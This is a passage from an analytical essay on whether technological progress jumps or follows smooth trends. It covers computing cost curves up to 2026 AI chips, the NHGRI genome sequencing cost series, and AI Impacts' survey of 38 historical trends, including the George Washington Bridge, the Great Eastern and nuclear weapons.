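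Nagy and colleagues nevertheless resist Nordhaus's interpretation and do not regard their estimated kinks as technological revolutions. They argue that anyone who allows two trends has no reason to rule out a third, and they quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that a person can tell any story by choosing the segments. The objection has some force against Nordhaus's ten-year segments, but less against the 1944 kink, which a test identified and which coincides with a known change of technology. Both the kinked curve and Nordhaus's spline had to be continuous, so neither study could have found a jump.

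Nordhaus's figures don't neatly fit either the hyperbolic curve or a single kink in 1944. The hyperbolic curve implies that the time for cost to halve shortens steadily, but in his table it falls sharply in 1945, lengthens for three decades and then falls sharply again. A single kink can't explain the second fall. His data include ordinary machines as well as record-setting ones, which adds noise, but a slowdown that lasts for decades is hard to attribute to noise.

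### Moore's law and the end of rising clock speeds

Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip, though many accounts of this history treat it as a law about computing speed. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component had roughly doubled every year. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. According to Koomey and colleagues, Moore never stated the popular version, in which computing performance doubles every 18 months, although Nordhaus attributes an 18-month forecast to him. The number of transistors on a microprocessor doubled about every 1.8 years between 1971 and 2006, and the performance of personal computers doubled every 1.5 years between 1975 and 2009.

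Over 30 years, doubling every 18 months produces a millionfold gain, compared with about 33,000-fold for doubling every two years. The choice of doubling time also affects how to read Nordhaus's finding that computing power grew 18 percentage points a year faster than Moore's law between 1982 and 2001. If he used the 18-month version, as his discussion suggests, the lead over the two-year version would be nearly 30 points.

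Koomey and colleagues suggest that transistor counts have grown so steadily because engineers treated Moore's law as a target and paced their work to meet it, which made the forecast partly self-fulfilling. If so, the smooth curve may reflect how the industry plans more than how hard the technical problems were.

For decades, transistors got faster as they got smaller. Under a rule known as Dennard scaling, a chip's power consumption depended on its area, not its number of transistors, so designers could double the number in the same area without producing more heat. The rule failed around 2004. Chips could no longer shed the heat from ever faster operation, and clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, stopped rising exponentially. Manufacturers kept adding transistors and used them to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. A logarithmic chart of clock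 speed therefore has an obvious kink around 2004, while a chart of transistor counts for the same chips stays straight.

In their post *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Rieber and Luke Muehlhauser note that Kurzweil's 2005 book extended the clock-speed line to 2016 on the basis of an industry roadmap, and that real chips fell far short. Progress in other parts of the computer slowed at other times. The capacity of memory chips quadrupled every three years for two decades, doubled every two years from 1998, and then doubled only once between 2006 and 2010, giving logarithmic rates of 46%, 35% and 17% a year. Hard drives had been getting cheaper for about 30 years when floods in Thailand wrecked factories in 2011 and prices rose.

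Rieber also attributes one long argument to the meaning of the word "exponential". The researcher Ilkka Tuomi had denied that computing trends were exponential, by which he meant growing at a constant percentage rate. Kurzweil replied as though Tuomi had called progress linear, and pointed out how much better his new computer was than the one he had used in 1967. Both could be right, because computers can improve enormously even if their rate of improvement varies.

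### How the choice of metric changes the curve

Official price indexes show a much slower decline than Nordhaus's estimates. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis index for computers and related equipment fell by 18.7% a year after inflation between 1969 and 2004, while Nordhaus's cost of computing power fell by 50.7% a year between 1969 and 2005. (His text, unlike his table, gives 23% for the official index.) Compounded continuously over 35 years, the official rate makes computers about 700 times cheaper, and Nordhaus's makes computing about 50 million times cheaper. Both are plausible straight lines on a logarithmic axis, and a reader cannot tell from their shape which one to believe.

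The two series measure different things. Government statisticians adjusted for a computer's features, such as its memory and disk, and Nordhaus notes that their indexes contained no direct measure of performance. The price of a computer also covers more than calculation. In late 2005, the processor accounted for $218 of the $809 price of one Dell machine. Nordhaus estimates that removing everything but computation from the price would change the decline over four decades only from 45% to 48% a year, which is small beside the gap with the official index. His series is clearly the better guide to the cost of calculation, but it is a poor guide to what households gained from a new computer, because much of what they paid for was not calculation.

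Power per machine can also mislead when people switch to cheaper machines. Nordhaus's median machine barely doubled in power from the 1970s to the 1980s, yet its cost per unit of power fell more than twelvefold. Small personal computers had probably pulled down the median power. Moravec describes a more extreme case in artificial intelligence research. Researchers had access to $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and personal computers in the 1990s. The machines became cheaper about as fast as computing did, so the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 million instructions per second for 30 years. It then rose a hundredfold in less than a decade. A chart of the power available to AI programs therefore has a sharp kink around 1990, although nothing comparable happened to the hardware at that time.

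Energy efficiency gives the smoothest line. Koomey and colleagues found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, close to the 1.52 years for personal computers alone. But the series starts with ENIAC, so it leaves out the break of the 1940s. The trend line also hides the wide spread between machines from 1959 to 1961, when transistors were replacing vacuum tubes and the most efficient machines on the market were about 100 times as efficient as the least.

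### Processors after 2000

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the cost series to 2022 with data on individual chips. They used two kinds of SPEC tests. One measures how fast a chip completes a single task, and the other measures how many tasks it completes in a given time, so extra cores raise the score. They also added graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel and have become the standard hardware for AI. Their published rates use base-10 logarithms, so the table multiplies them by 2.303 to match Nordhaus's.

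| Yearly fall in real cost (logarithmic rate) | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processors, average of four tests | 45% | 21% | 3% |
| Ordinary processors, many tasks at once (integer) | 59% | 25% | 12% |
| Ordinary processors, single task (integer) | 25% | 14% | 6% |
| Graphics processors (from 2006) | – | 33% | 19% |
| Both types, weighted by use in supercomputers | 44% | 23% | 14% |
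| Official chip price index | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Without the conversion, a reader comparing Coyle and Hampton's printed 19.5% for 2000–05 with Nordhaus's 60.8% would mistake a moderate slowdown for a collapse. Nordhaus also mixes scales once. His growth rate of 87% a year for the fastest supercomputer between 1993 and 2006 is an ordinary percentage, equal to a logarithmic rate of about 63%.

Between 2000 and 2022, the cost of computing fell almost a thousandfold on the many-task tests but little more than tenfold on the single-task ones. The chips were the same, but only the many-task work could be split between cores. For work that can't be split, the rapid fall in cost ended in the 2000s.

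Coyle and Hampton conclude that the decline in computing costs slowed in the mid-2010s "but not earlier". Their measure of performance on many tasks at once supports this, since it kept growing at the same pace until about 2015. Their cost estimates show an earlier slowdown, because the rate of decline for ordinary processors fell by more than half after 2005, and including graphics processors barely changes that. After 2015 the result depends mainly on the weight given to graphics processors, and nobody has good data on their share of use. If that weight reaches 5% by the end of the period, the combined cost falls by 4% a year, but if it reaches 50%, the cost falls by 19% a year. Coyle and Hampton also chose 2005 and 2015 as break years in advance, so the real changes may have come somewhat earlier or later.

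### AI chips up to 2026

The cost of computing on AI chips is falling faster again. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the combined performance of the chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew 49% a year after inflation (uncertainty range 36% to 66%), which is a logarithmic rate of 0.40 and a doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives this rate.

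The average again covers two different stretches. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from the American firm Nvidia. This looks like a kink, or even a jump, on a quarterly chart, but Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 was only slightly ahead of the average trend. It offered about 2.9 times the performance per dollar of the H100 in early 2023, which is 2.6 years of progress at the average rate, achieved in about 2.3 years. Even at the slower rate that Coyle and Hampton found for graphics processors, it would be only about three years ahead of trend. The GB300 also offers 37 times the performance per dollar of an Nvidia chip from 2016, which works out at the same 0.40 a year over nine years.

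The unit used to measure performance can affect a cost curve more than the choice of chip. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only operations on 32-bit numbers, which keeps old and new chips comparable but ignores the faster, less precise formats that much AI work now uses. According to figures that commenters exchanged under a 2023 forum post, an H100 performs 67 trillion general-purpose 32-bit operations a second, or nearly 4,000 trillion 8-bit ones on the most generous count. That is about 59 times as many, a difference equal to ten years of progress at the current rate. Coyle and Hampton cite evidence that the trends within each format are similar, so a chart is most likely to mislead if it switches format halfway. Epoch AI avoids most of this problem by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits per operation.

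Total computing capacity has grown much faster than performance per dollar. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Cheaper computing accounts for less than half of that growth on a logarithmic scale, and higher spending accounts for the rest.

The forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) extends Kurzweil's plot to 2023 and finds a doubling time of 0.93 years, which it expects to keep shrinking. It argues that computing would become about 10 times cheaper by 2030 under a constant exponential and about 1,000 times cheaper under the smooth accelerating curve, a gap wide enough to give a clear test of the accelerating curve. In the post's view, recent estimates look slow only because they cover a single technology nearing the top of its S-curve.

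One commenter, a former chip designer, replied that successive hundredfold improvements in price had taken 6, 9 and 11 years since 1997, which is slower than exponential. Epoch AI's data since then support the commenter's view. Even with a constant doubling time of 0.93 years, performance per dollar would have risen nearly eightfold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, but it rose only 2.5-fold. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch AI averages over all the chips that people bought, while Kurzweil's plot follows notable machines. A new technology could still restore the faster curve, but a theory that treats every slowdown as the end of one S-curve, with a steeper one to follow, is very hard to refute. The current rate of 0.40 a year is well below the 0.74 that Nordhaus found for 1985–95, and close to the rates of the first three decades after the war.

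## The cost of sequencing a human genome

Genome sequencing costs broke from their earlier trend in 2008, and quarterly records cover the change, whereas few reliable figures survive from the similar break in computing. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) began collecting costs from the sequencing centres it funds in 2001. Its chart shows the cost per genome on a logarithmic axis and includes a line for Moore's law, defined here as a halving of cost every two years, for comparison. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, describes the chart as iconic and explains how the institute calculated the figures.

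### Costs from 2001 to 2022

The table splits the series where its slope visibly changes. Choosing the dates this way makes the differences between periods slightly larger, but they are large enough to show up with other dates too.

| Period | Cost per genome | Yearly fall (logarithmic rate) | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2001–Oct 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 0.43 | 1.6 years |
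| Oct 2007–Oct 2008 | $7.1 million to $343,000 | 3.04 | 2.7 months |
| Oct 2008–Oct 2011 | $343,000 to $7,743 | 1.26 | 6.6 months |
| Oct 2011–April 2015 | $7,743 to $4,211 | 0.17 | 4.0 years |
| April–Oct 2015 | $4,211 to $1,245 | 2.44 | 3.4 months |
| Oct 2015–May 2022 | $1,245 to $525 | 0.13 | 5.3 years |

*Average cost of sequencing a human genome, 2001-2022 (USD Millions)* (HolonIQ, 2023) lists a final value of $525. The cost fell about 180,000-fold over the whole series, halving every 14 months on average, though the rate in each period differed considerably from that average. NHGRI does not adjust the figures for inflation, so real costs fell slightly faster.

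NHGRI draws attention to the "sudden and profound out-pacing of Moore's Law" from January 2008. Before then, the cost was falling a little faster than Moore's law, at 0.43 a year against 0.35. Since 2011 it has fallen more slowly than Moore's law. A genome cost about 370 times less than the Moore's law line implied in October 2011, but only about 140 times less in May 2022. The two lines on the chart have been getting closer for a decade, but this is easy to miss next to the steep drop in 2008.

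### The same fall on two axes

NHGRI's logarithmic axis runs from $100 to $100 million, a range of six powers of ten. The next table compares it with two ordinary axes. The first shows the cost per genome, from zero to $100 million. The second shows the inverse metric, the number of genomes that $1 million would buy, from zero to 2,000.

| Change | Factor | Share of height, cost, logarithmic axis | Share of height, cost, ordinary axis | Share of height, genomes per $1 million, ordinary axis |
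|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2001–March 2002 | 1.4 | 2% | 25% | 0.0002% |
| Oct 2007–Oct 2008 | 21 | 22% | 7% | 0.1% |
| April–Oct 2015 | 3.4 | 9% | 0.003% | 28% |

On an ordinary cost axis, the fall over an unremarkable half-year at the start of the series takes up nearly four times the height of the whole 2008 drop. Everything after October 2008 lies within half a millimetre of the bottom of a chart 15 centimetres tall. A rising metric, such as genomes per $1 million, has the opposite problem on an ordinary axis, where little seems to happen until 2015. On a logarithmic axis, the curves for the two metrics are mirror images, and the 2008 break is clear in both.

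An ordinary axis also suggests the wrong trend. Between 2001 and October 2007, the cost fell by an average of $14.5 million a year. A straight line at that rate would have reached zero around April 2008, so the actual cost in October 2008 was higher than that trend implied.

### Why the cost could fall within months

Because no machine can read a genome from end to end, laboratories break the DNA into pieces, determine the order of the bases (the four chemical letters of DNA) in each piece, and use computers to reassemble the resulting "reads". The Human Genome Project, which produced the first human sequence, relied on Sanger sequencing. This method copies a fragment many times and uses modified bases to stop the copying at different points, leaving copies that end at every position. A machine sorts the copies by length in a thin tube called a capillary and identifies the last base of each.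 The reads were long, at 500 to 600 bases, but every fragment needed its own preparation, reaction and capillary run, so sequencing twice as much DNA took almost twice as much work.

The newer, massively parallel machines attach millions of fragments to a surface and read them all at once. Illumina, now the largest maker, sells machines that add fluorescent bases and photograph the surface, and each round of photographs reveals one more base of every fragment. A run costs roughly the same however many fragments it reads, so doubling the number on the surface nearly halves the cost per base. Doubling the number of rounds does the same if the extra chemicals are cheap. Many such improvements need only new chemicals or software for a machine the laboratory already owns.

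The drop in cost was real, since the sequencing centres produced far more data on almost the same budget. According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, NHGRI's sequencing budget was about $124 million in 2007 and $123 million in 2008. Over the year to October 2008, the centres' quarterly output rose 52-fold, from about 30,000 megabases (millions of bases) to 1.6 million.

The curve nevertheless makes the new method's arrival look more abrupt than it was. Illumina (2025) dates massively parallel sequencing to 2005 and puts the cost of a genome on an early machine at around $1 million. NHGRI's figures reflect only Sanger sequencing up to October 2007 and only the newer methods from January 2008. They also exclude the cost of testing new kinds of machine, so the years of trial and development don't appear. Three centres supplied nearly all the data by then, and an average across thousands of laboratories,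 each replacing its machines at a different time, would probably have fallen more gradually.

### One jump or several fast years

The cost per genome roughly halved in each of the four quarters after October 2007, and then fell by about a third in each of the next six. It stalled for part of 2010 and fell almost fourfold in the following year. At the old rate of 0.43 a year, the biggest quarterly fall equalled about two years of progress in three months, which put the cost 1.7 years ahead of trend. No quarter came close to the ten-year threshold AI Impacts uses for a jump. The accumulated lead passed ten years in April 2010 and reached 12 in October 2011.

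The centres changed methods twice in quick succession. The series reflects machines from a company called 454 for a single quarter, then machines from Illumina and a competing system called SOLiD. The changes of method can therefore be separated from the improvements that followed. The table does this for the cost per genome and the cost per megabase of raw sequence, and gives the size of each change in years of progress at the old rate.

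| Period | Fall in cost per genome | Size in years | Fall in cost per megabase | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2007–Jan 2008, Sanger to 454 | 2.3-fold | 1.7 | 3.9-fold | 2.9 |
| Jan–April 2008, 454 to Illumina and SOLiD | 2.3-fold | 1.7 | 6.8-fold | 4.3 |
| April 2008–Oct 2011, no further switch | 175-fold | 8.6 | 175-fold | 8.6 |
| Whole period | 923-fold | 12.0 | 4,600-fold | 15.8 |

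Measured by cost per genome, less than a third of the lead came from the changes of method, and the rest came from three and a half years of unusually fast improvement. Measured by cost per megabase, the changes of method account for nearly half, and the curve has something like a step in early 2008. The genome curve is better described as having two kinks, because progress sped up at the start of 2008 and slowed around the end of 2011 to less than half its original pace. A historian with figures only for October 2007 and October 2011 would see a 12-year jump.

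DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, a summary of the data, describes the break as a decade of cost reduction in a single year. That is about right for the cost per megabase, which fell by 11 years' worth in the year to October 2008, but the cost per genome fell by seven years' worth.

These sizes depend on the old trend, which is uncertain. The cost halved between October 2003 and April 2004, but some of that fall may reflect a change in accounting. Around that time, NHGRI stopped counting "fully loaded" costs, which included technology and software development, and began to count production costs alone. From October 2004 to October 2007, the rate was only 0.32 a year, and at that rate the lead in October 2011 was between 17 and 18 years. At either rate, the lead later shrank. If the 2001–07 trend had continued, the cost would have reached its May 2022 level of $525 in early 2030, so the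 lead had fallen from 12 years to about eight by May 2022.

The closest thing to a jump came in 2015, when the cost fell threefold in one quarter. The centres had brought in Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, which used largely the same chemistry but ran many instruments in parallel. Progress had been so slow since 2011 that this one quarter put the cost about six years ahead of its recent trend. The first year of the 2008 drop had put it equally far ahead of the 2001–07 trend. At the 2001–07 rate, the 2015 fall would have put the cost little more than two years ahead.

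### How assumptions about coverage affect the join

The cost per genome is a calculation, not the bill for an actual genome. NHGRI multiplies the cost per megabase by the 3,000 megabases of a human genome and by the coverage, the average number of times that the machines read each base:

cost per genome = cost per megabase × 3,000 × coverage.

Short reads are harder to piece together, so NHGRI assumes more coverage for them. It uses sixfold coverage for Sanger reads, tenfold for 454 reads of 300 to 400 bases, and 30-fold for Illumina and SOLiD reads of 75 to 150 bases. In October 2007, $397.09 per megabase × 3,000 megabases × 6 gave $7.1 million. In April 2008, $15.03 × 3,000 × 30 gave $1.35 million, whereas sixfold coverage would have given $271,000. The change in assumed coverage therefore shrinks the drop by a factor of five, equivalent to 3.8 years of decline at the old rate, and explains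 the whole difference between the two metrics in the table above.

Some adjustment is clearly necessary, because six reads per base of very short fragments would not produce a usable genome, but the right size is less clear. The new figures assume that the reads can be matched against an existing reference genome, and NHGRI acknowledges that coverage would have to be higher without one. The Sanger figures are for a sequence of about the quality of the Human Genome Project's working draft, which had no such reference. Wetterstrand and LoTempio remark that the $1,000 genome is really "the $1000 alignment". Each doubling of the coverage needed for a like-for-like comparison would reduce the drop by another 1.6 years.

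### What the series counts

NHGRI's figures include labour, chemicals, overheads, basic data processing and the cost of instruments spread over three years. They leave out quality control, technology development and most of the analysis, including assembling the sequence and finding and interpreting variants. They also differ from the total costs of particular projects. NHGRI put the cost of a human-sized genome at $13.8 million in October 2005, but the dog genome, which is similar in size and was published that year, cost about $30 million over the life of the project.

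The choice of starting point matters even more. Popular accounts often begin with the Human Genome Project's $2.7 billion, but that sum also paid for mapping, work on other organisms and bioethics. NHGRI estimates that the first human sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion, and that a second one in 2003 would have cost about $50 million. A chart that connected the $2.7 billion to the 2001 figure would show an additional 28-fold fall, almost all of it because the two figures cover different things.

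The omitted costs have also become more important. *Next-Generation Sequencing in Infectious-Disease Diagnostics*, a review of sequencing in medicine, puts the full cost of a clinical genome test at about $3,400, including interpretation. *The cost and cost-effectiveness of whole-exome and whole-genome sequencing* reports detailed estimates of roughly £2,100 to £4,400 per genome in 2024 pounds. If the sequence itself costs $200, making it free would lower a $3,400 bill by only 6%. But in cancer care, where laboratories read tumour DNA many more times, *Implementing whole genome and transcriptome sequencing for cancer patients in routine healthcare* found that consumables were still the main cost.

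### Prices since 2022

The official series appears to have stopped. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) still ended in 2022 when an archive copied it in August 2026. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that any single curve will replace the official series, because different machines now produce different kinds of sequence. The last points in the series are also based on little sequencing. The centres' recorded output in the final quarter was enough for about 23 human genomes at 30-fold coverage, compared with about 18,000 in the quarter to November 2019.

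Manufacturers' prices have continued to fall. Illumina quoted around $200 a genome in August 2025. Its competitor Ultima Genomics advertised a price of $80 in February 2025 and announced one of $60 in October 2026 (Ultima Genomics, 2025, 2026). These prices usually assume machines running at full capacity and exclude preparing the samples and storing the data. Long reads are more useful for assembling a genome from scratch but cost more. PacBio (2026) lists them at $345 a genome.

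Prices at university laboratories give a better idea of what a researcher pays. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Ultima Short Read Sequencing* lists member prices of $3,242 for a wafer, the disc on which an Ultima machine reads DNA, and $70 for preparing each sample. University of Minnesota Genomics Center's *Ultima UG100 WGS* describes a 2025 project that put 24 human genomes on each wafer, with an average coverage of about 44-fold in the first samples. Together these figures imply about $205 a genome, or roughly $160 if the laboratory put more samples on each wafer and accepted 30-fold coverage. Human Longevity (2026) advertised a genome to the public for $599.

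Adding Ultima's $60 to the end of NHGRI's series would imply a fall of 0.49 a year since May 2022, faster than before 2008, and would create an apparent new kink in the chart. Most of that acceleration would come from switching from the centres' costs to a manufacturer's headline price. Ultima's price fell by about 0.17 a year between February 2025 and October 2026, and Illumina's figures of $1,000 in 2015 and $200 in 2025 give 0.16. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because a single seller's prices don't include what buyers save by moving to a cheaper competitor, but these prices show no sign of another acceleration like the one in 2008.

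## A search for jumps in 38 historical trends

Computing and genome sequencing attract attention because both improved so spectacularly, so neither is a good guide to how often technologies jump in general. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts looked for jumps in a much wider range of trends, from the height of the pyramids to the strength of chess programs. Its researchers wanted a base rate, the general frequency of jumps in technology, to help them judge whether AI was likely to advance in a sudden leap. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a page that the group updated until April 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 case studies. In those trends, ten events each clearly put a metric more than a century ahead of its past trend. (Grace counts 37 trends at the start of the summary and 38 at the end.)

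### Choosing cases and metrics

The researchers collected about 90 suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty on their website and searched Google Images for graphs that showed abrupt changes. When AI Impacts described the method in December 2019, about 50 suggestions were still unexamined or unfinished, often because nobody had found suitable data.

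For each case, the researchers then chose what to measure. A new cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, might affect how much cotton a worker can clean in a day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth, or the number of injuries. They favoured metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and had easily available data. They avoided metrics that would jump for trivial reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and metrics nearly identical to ones they already knew had jumped.

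### Measuring each advance

At each point in a series, a researcher judged by eye whether progress so far looked linear or exponential, and how far back the current trend went. A series that didn't curve upwards usually counted as linear. The researchers calculated the past rate as the average between the first and last points of the chosen stretch, rather than the slope of a line fitted to all of its points, so an error in either end point directly affected the rate. They then measured the next advance in years of progress at that rate, and recorded anything over ten years as a jump and anything over 100 as a large one. The first two points of a series could not count as jumps because there was no earlier trend to compare them with.

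Finally, Grace judged whether each jump was robust, meaning that it clearly departed from an established trend. This step was necessary because noise in sparse data can look like a jump. The book production series, for example, is noisy and has roughly one point per century, so it can be expected to sometimes be a hundred years ahead of any curve drawn through it.

| | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Robust, over 10 years | Robust, over 100 years |
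|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 (53%) | 15 (39%) | 16 (42%) | 12 (32%) |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Grace used judgement to exclude 68 of the 88 jumps, including 25 of the 39 large ones, so the headline results depend heavily on that judgement. Grace expects the data to contain many small errors, but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten largest events.

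### The ten events

Four of the ten events raised the speed of crossing the Atlantic: two telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight and the first intercontinental missile. The table lists the other six.

| Event | Metric | Record before and after | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | 13 m to 62.5 m | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship tonnage | About 3,800 to 22,990 | 416 |
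| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | At least 7,280 m to 42,300 m | 227 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 564 m to 1,067 m | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of mass (TNT = 1) | About 2 to 4,500 | About 7,000 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 35 K to 93 K | 140 |

The Paris Gun entry contains one of the small errors Grace expected. Grace gives the previous altitude record as about a mile, set by another German gun, but AI Impacts lists a balloon that reached 7,280 metres in 1803.

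In at least five of these six cases, the metric had been growing by about 1% a year or less. The height of the tallest structures, for instance, had taken some 7,000 years to rise from 5 metres to 13. Measuring jumps in years favours such slow-moving metrics. A metric that doubles every two years would have to jump by 15 powers of ten to get 100 years ahead, which is the full range of Nordhaus's chart of computing power. No computing technology could realistically have made this list.

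The jumps are also concentrated in one kind of metric. AI Impacts distinguishes features, which are good to have but not the main purpose of the work, from measures of overall performance. It also separates metrics of usable products from technical metrics.

| Kind of metric | Trends | Jumps over 10 years | Jumps per trend | Trends with a jump over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features, such as ship size | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 11 |
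| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Product performance, such as cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Others | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 1 |

The Paris Gun is a good example of a jump in a feature. The German army built it to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. It carried a small payload, wore out its barrels quickly and was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Its shells set an altitude record only because they had to fly high to reach Paris. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone had a use for it.

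Jumps often coincided with lasting changes in growth rate. Grace saw a fairly sharp change in growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. If the pattern is real, a jump is a warning that further fast progress may follow. But Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and part of the pattern may come from the method, since a sharp change in growth rate can register as a jump under the size-in-years formula.

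### One bridge on two trends

In 1931 the George Washington Bridge opened in New York with a main span of about 1,067 metres, which ASCE's *George Washington Bridge*, a page by the American Society of Civil Engineers, describes as "virtually double" that of its largest predecessor. The record had risen from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929. On a linear trend, the calculation is

yearly slope = (564 − 176)/103 = 3.77 metres,

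size in years = (1,067 − 564)/3.77 − 2 ≈ 132.

On an exponential trend, it is

growth rate = ln(564/176)/103 = 0.0113,

size in years = ln(1,067/564)/0.0113 − 2 ≈ 54.

The two results come from the same three measurements, but only the first passes the 100-year threshold. Using the second result would shorten the list from ten events to nine.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* uses linear trends, although the group tends to prefer exponential ones when in doubt. The group acknowledges that neither shape fits the history well. It counts eight jumps in record spans, four of them equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate, but only five of the eight remained when the researchers tried other linear trends. Grace considers the George Washington Bridge the only one clearly out of line with what came before.

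Later bridges fit the exponential trend better than the linear one. The Akashi-Kaikyo Bridge in Japan raised the record to 1,991 metres in 1998. Between 1931 and 1998 the record grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.9% a year, not far from the 1.1% of the century before 1929, but the pace in metres more than tripled, from 3.8 to 13.8 a year. The George Washington Bridge therefore looks like a clean jump on a logarithmic axis, with almost the same slope on either side, but like the start of an era of faster growth on an ordinary axis. If a constant percentage rate fits both periods and a constant number of metres a year does not, 54 years is the better estimate of how far ahead the bridge was.

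### A ship 400 years ahead, or 11

The *Great Eastern*, an iron steamship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel, is an even more extreme case. It was about six times as large by volume as any other ship afloat. AI Impacts had no long data series for ships in general, so it used the largest warships of the British Royal Navy as a proxy. The world's largest ship three years before the *Great Eastern* was only slightly bigger than the largest warship, which makes this substitution less risky.

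AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) puts the *Great Eastern* 416 years ahead of an exponential trend by tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead by displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside. These results imply that naval ships had been growing by only about 0.4% a year. But growth had sped up, with the largest warship going from 2,530 tons in 1804 to 3,759 in 1852, or about 0.8% a year. At that rate, the *Great Eastern* would have been a little over 200 years ahead.

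A curve that keeps accelerating reduces the figure much further. AI Impacts found that 1/tonnage³ fell in nearly a straight line, which means that tonnage followed a hyperbola:

tonnage = [1/(*c* × year + *d*)]^(1/3).

Here *c* is negative, so the denominator shrinks every year. It reaches zero in about 1869, when the curve predicts ships of unlimited size. Measured against this curve, the *Great Eastern* was 11 years ahead by tonnage and 13 by displacement. Fitting a hyperbola also removes every jump of more than ten years from the naval series, which otherwise has 11 such jumps by tonnage and six by displacement.

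These figures are low mostly because of the curve, not the ship. The curve predicts infinitely large ships 11 years after this one, so a ship of any size could be at most 11 years ahead. The hyperbola fits the earlier warships well, but AI Impacts chose it after seeing the data, and it soon failed as a forecast, since nobody launched a ship of greater gross tonnage for more than 40 years.

Another way to measure the ship's lead is to count the years the rest of the industry took to catch up. Other ships passed the *Great Eastern* in length in 1899, in gross tonnage in 1901 and in passenger capacity in 1913, or 41, 43 and 55 years after its launch. *Discontinuous Progress*, an independent study by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, likewise gives about 40 years for its length of 211 metres. On an exponential trend, measuring length instead of volume does not change the size of a jump in years. A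 ship six times as large needs to be only 1.8 times as long, but the past growth rate shrinks in the same proportion as the jump. The gap between 40 and 400 years must therefore come from the comparison with different ships or from the use of hindsight.

Catching up is also an imperfect measure. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, never filled its holds and ended up laying telegraph cables. Shipbuilders may have waited to match its size because nobody wanted a ship that large, not because they couldn't build one.

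### Explosives by weight and by cost

The arrival of nuclear weapons shows up as a jump on any reasonable choice of trend or axis. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. "Fat Man", the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. On a linear axis, everything before 1945 looks flat, and even on a logarithmic axis from 0.1 to 10,000, the jump takes up two thirds of the height.

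AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* calculates that nuclear weapons put explosives around 7,000 years ahead of an exponential trend, or more than 3,000 years ahead if the trend leaves out early gunpowder. A linear trend of 1.5 units per thousand years would put the lead at about three million years. Every version of the trend shows an enormous jump, although the number of years means little at this scale.

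The cost of the same explosive power is another matter. The table converts all prices to 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost of power equal to a ton of TNT |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | about $10,400 |
| Early nuclear bomb, cost of one more | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear bombs, including development and factories | $111,000 |
| Planned US weapons, 2013 | about $400 |

The first nuclear bombs therefore cost more than TNT for the same explosive power, even without the cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that developed them. The comparison is rough, since the conventional prices exclude bomb casings, and the cost of a single nuclear bomb comes from an anecdote about an admiral's remark before the Nagasaki flight. AI Impacts also had no earlier price trend from which to measure a jump. Still, the evidence makes a sudden drop in cost unlikely. Costs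 may have fallen a great deal later, although some of the weapons in the 2013 plan were probably refurbished.

The jump in explosive power came from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. A given mass of nuclear fuel holds far more energy than the same mass of any chemical, so there was no series of slightly better explosives in between. Cost had no such gap, because the cost of a new energy source depends on its materials and factories. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a more general reason for the contrast. People search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and if many small improvements are available, they find them one by one, so progress on those metrics would be smooth. The low number of jumps in product performance fits this idea. AI Impacts also found no jumps in its three metrics of overall value, but with so few metrics,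 and with cost and overall value hard to measure, it could easily have missed some.

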